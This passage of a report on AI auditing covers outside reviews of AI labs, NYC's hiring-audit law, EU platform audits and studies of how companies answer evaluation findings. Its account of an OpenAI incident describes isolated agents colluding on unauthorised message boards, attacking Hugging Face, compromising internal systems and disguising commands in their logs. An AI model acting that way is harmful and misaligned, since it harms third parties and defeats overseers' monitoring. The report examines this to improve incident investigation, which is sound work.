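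A revision in April 2026 reduced this weakness by giving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, the power to request an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers how to select reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews should contain. METR has carried out outside reviews under the new policy, but how often such reviews happen in future may depend on how actively the trust uses its powers.

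### Six days at OpenAI

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another joined in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an outside analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about the conditions under which the investigators worked.

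Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they cooperated and whether they concealed their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

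The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could therefore explain much about what the agents did, but could not determine whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

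They couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That is a reasonable precaution with a dangerous system, but it prevented anyone from testing whether the model would do the same under slightly different conditions.

OpenAI chose which records to hand over. On the first two visits it provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. On the third it added many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check whether the set was complete, METR drew a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Auditors of other subjects could use the same method. For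 example, an auditor with a company's list of customer complaints could sample complaints from a separate source, such as a consumer organisation, and check how many appear on the list.

The records were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but acknowledged that it could have missed this. The agents had also learned to disguise commands in their own logs. METR found such disguises in roughly 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check on both problems, if OpenAI had allowed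 one to read the transcripts.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers can't judge a redaction for themselves, so it is valuable that METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

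To its credit, METR disclosed in a footnote to the report that it depends on good relationships with companies and knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and called for the access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have. The comparison is good because those investigators don't need an airline's permission. According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face incident didn't trigger mandatory reporting because California's SB 53 has a very narrow definition of the incidents developers must report.

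The investigation was still much better than none. It produced a detailed public account within weeks, and OpenAI provided more data when the investigators asked. But the same terms would be a poor model for an ethical audit. If a chatbot insulted people who write in a certain dialect, investigators under those terms could report what it said. They could not report why training produced the insults or whether the repair worked, which is probably what the insulted customers would most want to know.

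### Proposal and practice side by side

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko reports that the evaluators would have access comparable to Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

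Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, objected that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that a million files can be as useless as none. At OpenAI, METR's team spoke to nine researchers in some depth, which helped them understand how the company had assembled its data. Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards also warned that evaluators who share an office and socialise with employees may become reluctant to criticise them. Rotating evaluators would reduce that risk, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

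The table compares Brundage and colleagues' proposal with the best recent work on catastrophic risk and with the usual conditions for outside work on ethics.

| | Proposal | Best recent practice on catastrophic risk | Usual practice on ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Comparable to a trusted engineer's, under secure conditions | Internal models, raw reasoning and some private records | Ordinary accounts and public APIs |
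| Scope | The whole company, including security and decision-making | Particular risks, often with questions agreed in advance | Model behaviour, with little on labour, energy or training data |
| Frequency | Continuous monitoring, with findings that lapse when systems change | Reviews about six months apart and single investigations | Separate studies, with some repeated benchmarks and indices |
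| Independence | Access and income that don't depend on the findings | No fee in METR's case, but access by invitation | No invitation needed, but companies can close accounts |
| Publication | Standard public reports with justified redactions | Detailed and sometimes critical reports, which companies may redact | Researchers decide what to publish |

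## Do audits change what companies do?

Better access and more money for auditors achieve little if companies ignore the findings. A company can respond to a finding in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose the energy supplier learns that its chat assistant mentions the hardship plan less often to one group of customers. The supplier could fix the defect by adjusting the assistant until the gap closes. It could also change where it uses the assistant, by having staff answer debt questions instead. Or it could leave the assistant and its use unchanged and only publish a page about its commitment to fairness.

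A published statement is the easiest response for outsiders to see, but it is the weakest evidence that customers are better off. Facebook, for example, broke its promise about discriminatory advertisements. The facts that companies disclosed after seeing their provisional Transparency Index scores were useful, but they were also only statements.

### The companies named in *Gender Shades*

The best-known evidence that publishing audit findings leads companies to fix their products comes from face analysis. The *Gender Shades* audit covered gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested those three products and added ones from Amazon and Kairos.

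| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit improved within months, while Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, had error rates similar to those the named companies had started with. This is good evidence that naming companies can get a defect fixed. But Amazon and Kairos may have been improving too, since nobody had measured them the first time. The second audit also reused the first one's photographs, so a company that had obtained them could have tuned its product to the test.

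Whether the police should use a classifier is a separate question from how accurate it is. In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year. Both companies acted during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so it is impossible to say how much the audits contributed.

### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

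The audit has to report the impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group) for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The ratio for Black applicants is 0.436 / 0.517 = 0.84. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

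Only one ratio in the city's example is below 0.8. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, compared with 52.2% of white men, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. These women also make up less than 2% of applicants, so the rules would let the auditor leave them out.

Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This comparison can miss a large difference among the top candidates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 candidates are 16 men and four women. The official ratio is 1.0 because the shares above the median are equal, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

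The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that number, although other laws against discrimination still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect.

### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the search and a follow-up survey found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, with 11 employers publishing both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

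Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

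An employer with no visible audit report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may be waiting for an auditor, may be unaware of the law, or may have put the report where nobody can find it. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City because of the law. The law changed that employer's decision, but an outsider couldn't tell this apart from evasion. Applicants may not have benefited from the change, because the people who replaced the tool may be biased too, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

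Some employers seem to hide bad results. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York City took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories. Fines under the law reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. A lawyer might therefore reasonably advise a client not to publish an unfavorable audit.

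The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so compliance may differ in other kinds of work. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

### What the published audits reveal

Even the published audits are hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found that 53% of 116 audits published by November 2024 contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Both results can be true because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. An audit with 30 independent ratios, each with a nine-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, would have about an even chance of containing at least one such ratio.

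In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, which adds to the uncertainty. Suppose a tool selects half of the men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 150 = 27% and the ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women it selected, the ratio would be 1.2.

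Gerchick and colleagues applied this kind of worst case to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of real applicants' records. Some auditors produced the scores with a random number generator, so those scores don't measure how the tool treats people.

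Researchers would have to compare results over time to find out whether the audits led to better tools. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could find 2024 successors for only 13. Some of the newer reports used data from the same period as the old ones. Many also lacked a version number for the tool, so a better ratio could reflect a fix to the tool, a different group of applicants or a different choice of data. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one, and the researchers could compare the two only because they had saved copies.

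### One problem or seventeen?

The city has done little to enforce the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for enforcing it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached it. The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

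The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It has since gained more staff, a data analysis division and a commissioner known for tough enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the hiring tools they use, though the firm sells compliance advice and so has an interest in emphasising the risk.

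New York's experience is therefore strong evidence against audit rules under which companies decide whether they are covered, no result counts as a failure and the regulator rarely checks. It is much weaker evidence against compulsory audits in general.

### Audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves companies less room to exempt themselves. The European Commission decides which platforms and search engines count as very large, and Article 37 requires each of these to undergo an independent audit at least once a year (*Addressing the regulatory gap*, 2024). The auditor must assess, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether the company complies. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes this duty as part of the foundation for a new auditing industry.

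Unlike a New York audit, an audit under Article 37 ends in an overall opinion. According to the text of the article in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), this must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to set out what it will do or justify not following a recommendation.

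The first reports came out in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which examines some of them, lists two large accounting firms as auditors, EY for Facebook and Instagram and KPMG for TikTok. The auditors' conclusions concern legal duties, so it is hard to infer effects on users from them. For example, a platform must offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling the user. An auditor can confirm that the option exists and works, but this doesn't show that people use it or that they see less harmful material when they do.

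The quality of such an audit depends heavily on whether the auditor examines content as well as procedures. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) discusses the role of sampling and legal analysis of content in these audits. Suppose a platform states that its moderators remove illegal threats within a day. An auditor could read the moderators' instructions, which would show what they are supposed to do. Or the auditor could draw a random sample of reported posts in each language, have lawyers decide which ones were illegal, and check how long those stayed online. The sample could reveal, for example, that moderators miss most threats in Slovenian.

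An auditor who starts from a company's own list of risks may miss whatever the company left out. X, for example, left Grok out of its risk reports.

The yearly audits should eventually provide better evidence than New York's scattered reports. A researcher could take a recommendation from one report, find the platform's reply, and check the next audit for the same problem. But an improved verdict could mean only that the platform had written better documents, so the researcher would also have to test the product.

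### Responses to voluntary evaluations

The broadest evidence on voluntary evaluations of advanced models comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. The researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

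The researchers then looked for a public response from the company. They counted only specific and proportionate measures, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

Governments did little more. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had a documented influence on policy, but only one had led to binding action.

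The 86% of findings with no documented response may include some that companies acted on. If a developer quietly retrained its model after reading a report, or announced a new safeguard without mentioning the report, the finding would count as having no response. Companies also had at most a few months to respond to findings from August 2026. Some of the 25 documented responses may not have fixed the defect, because a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work.

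The coding also involves judgement, since people can disagree about which risks are significant and which responses are proportionate. The researchers selected hazards using the developers' safety frameworks, which mostly concern catastrophic risk, so the study provides little evidence on how companies respond to findings of bias or privacy leaks. Companies may respond more readily when a defect embarrasses them in front of customers, or less readily when no safety team is responsible for fixing it.

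Companies also have their own test results, which makes it harder to credit outsiders with a change. A developer that fixes a problem after an external report may already have known about it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Developers helped fund some of the external ones.

The Belfer researchers recommend formal processes for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. Even requiring companies to reply in writing would help. A company could still reject a finding, but it would have to give a reason, so researchers would not have to guess what its silence meant.

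### Can a weak audit do harm?

Some critics think that weak audits are worse than none, because they make a product or an industry look safer than it is. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a broad version of this argument. It objects that current arrangements let companies carry on until an evaluator shows that a system is dangerous, when companies should have to show that it is safe. It adds that evaluators admit they cannot establish that a system is safe.

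Some claims about audits in New York have been exaggerated. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave "passes" to tools even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. News outlets also wrongly told readers that the law made companies prove their software was free of bias.

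It is less clear whether these claims misled many people. Trained students usually couldn't find the reports in half an hour, so the reports can have reassured few job applicants. Employers choosing software and politicians considering stricter laws are more likely to have been reassured, but showing this would require evidence of what they believed and how it affected their decisions.

The same danger exists when companies promise to give outside evaluators access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding outside evaluation despite doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. As the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, this promise should not reassure anyone until the evaluators produce useful results.

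Defenders of weak audits argue that the audits create records other people can use, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. Because the employers had posted their audits, the Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems that the city had missed. Gerchick and colleagues used the same kind of documents to build a public dataset, calculate how much the missing data could matter, and recommend a central archive of audits with version numbers for the tools.

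Less evidence supports the claim that weak audits create norms. NIST measured demographic differences in face recognition after *Gender Shades*, which is consistent with a new norm, but it might have done so anyway. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies more than a year after the law took effect.

The defence based on records works only if readers can check the audit report. If the report gives the number of applicants in each group, the number selected and the number with missing data, readers can catch the auditor's mistakes. A "passed" badge offers the same reassurance without the information needed to correct it. Legislators who can't get a rigorous audit into law could therefore at least require the underlying counts to be published.

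### Why causal evidence is thin

To find out what an audit changed, researchers need to know what the company would have done without it. They rarely know this, partly because companies face other pressures at the same time. For example, if the two largest counts of Grok's sexualised images had come out a fortnight earlier, people might well have credited them with X's restrictions.

Companies that volunteer for audits also differ from those that refuse, and may be more willing to fix problems even without an audit. Compulsory audits avoid this difficulty but can leave researchers with no comparison group. Illinois will require audits of all existing large frontier developers from the same date in 2028, so there will be no similar unaudited developers. In New York, employers didn't have to publish selection rates before the law took effect, which makes it hard to tell whether hiring has become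 fairer.

The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat provides better evidence because the researchers randomly chose which factories would have the reformed audits. This let them compare similar factories under the old and new arrangements. The reforms made auditors more truthful and led factories to pollute less. Audits can therefore change conduct, at least when the auditors are independent and a regulator can punish the violations they find.

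A regulator could run a similar experiment with AI products. If it could audit only 100 of 200 customer-service chatbots in the first year, it could choose them by lottery and send the same paired prompts to all 200 before and after the audits. Suppose the average gap between groups fell by four percentage points among the audited chatbots and by three among the others. The audits' effect would be about one point, but a researcher who looked only at the audited chatbots would attribute all four points to the audits.
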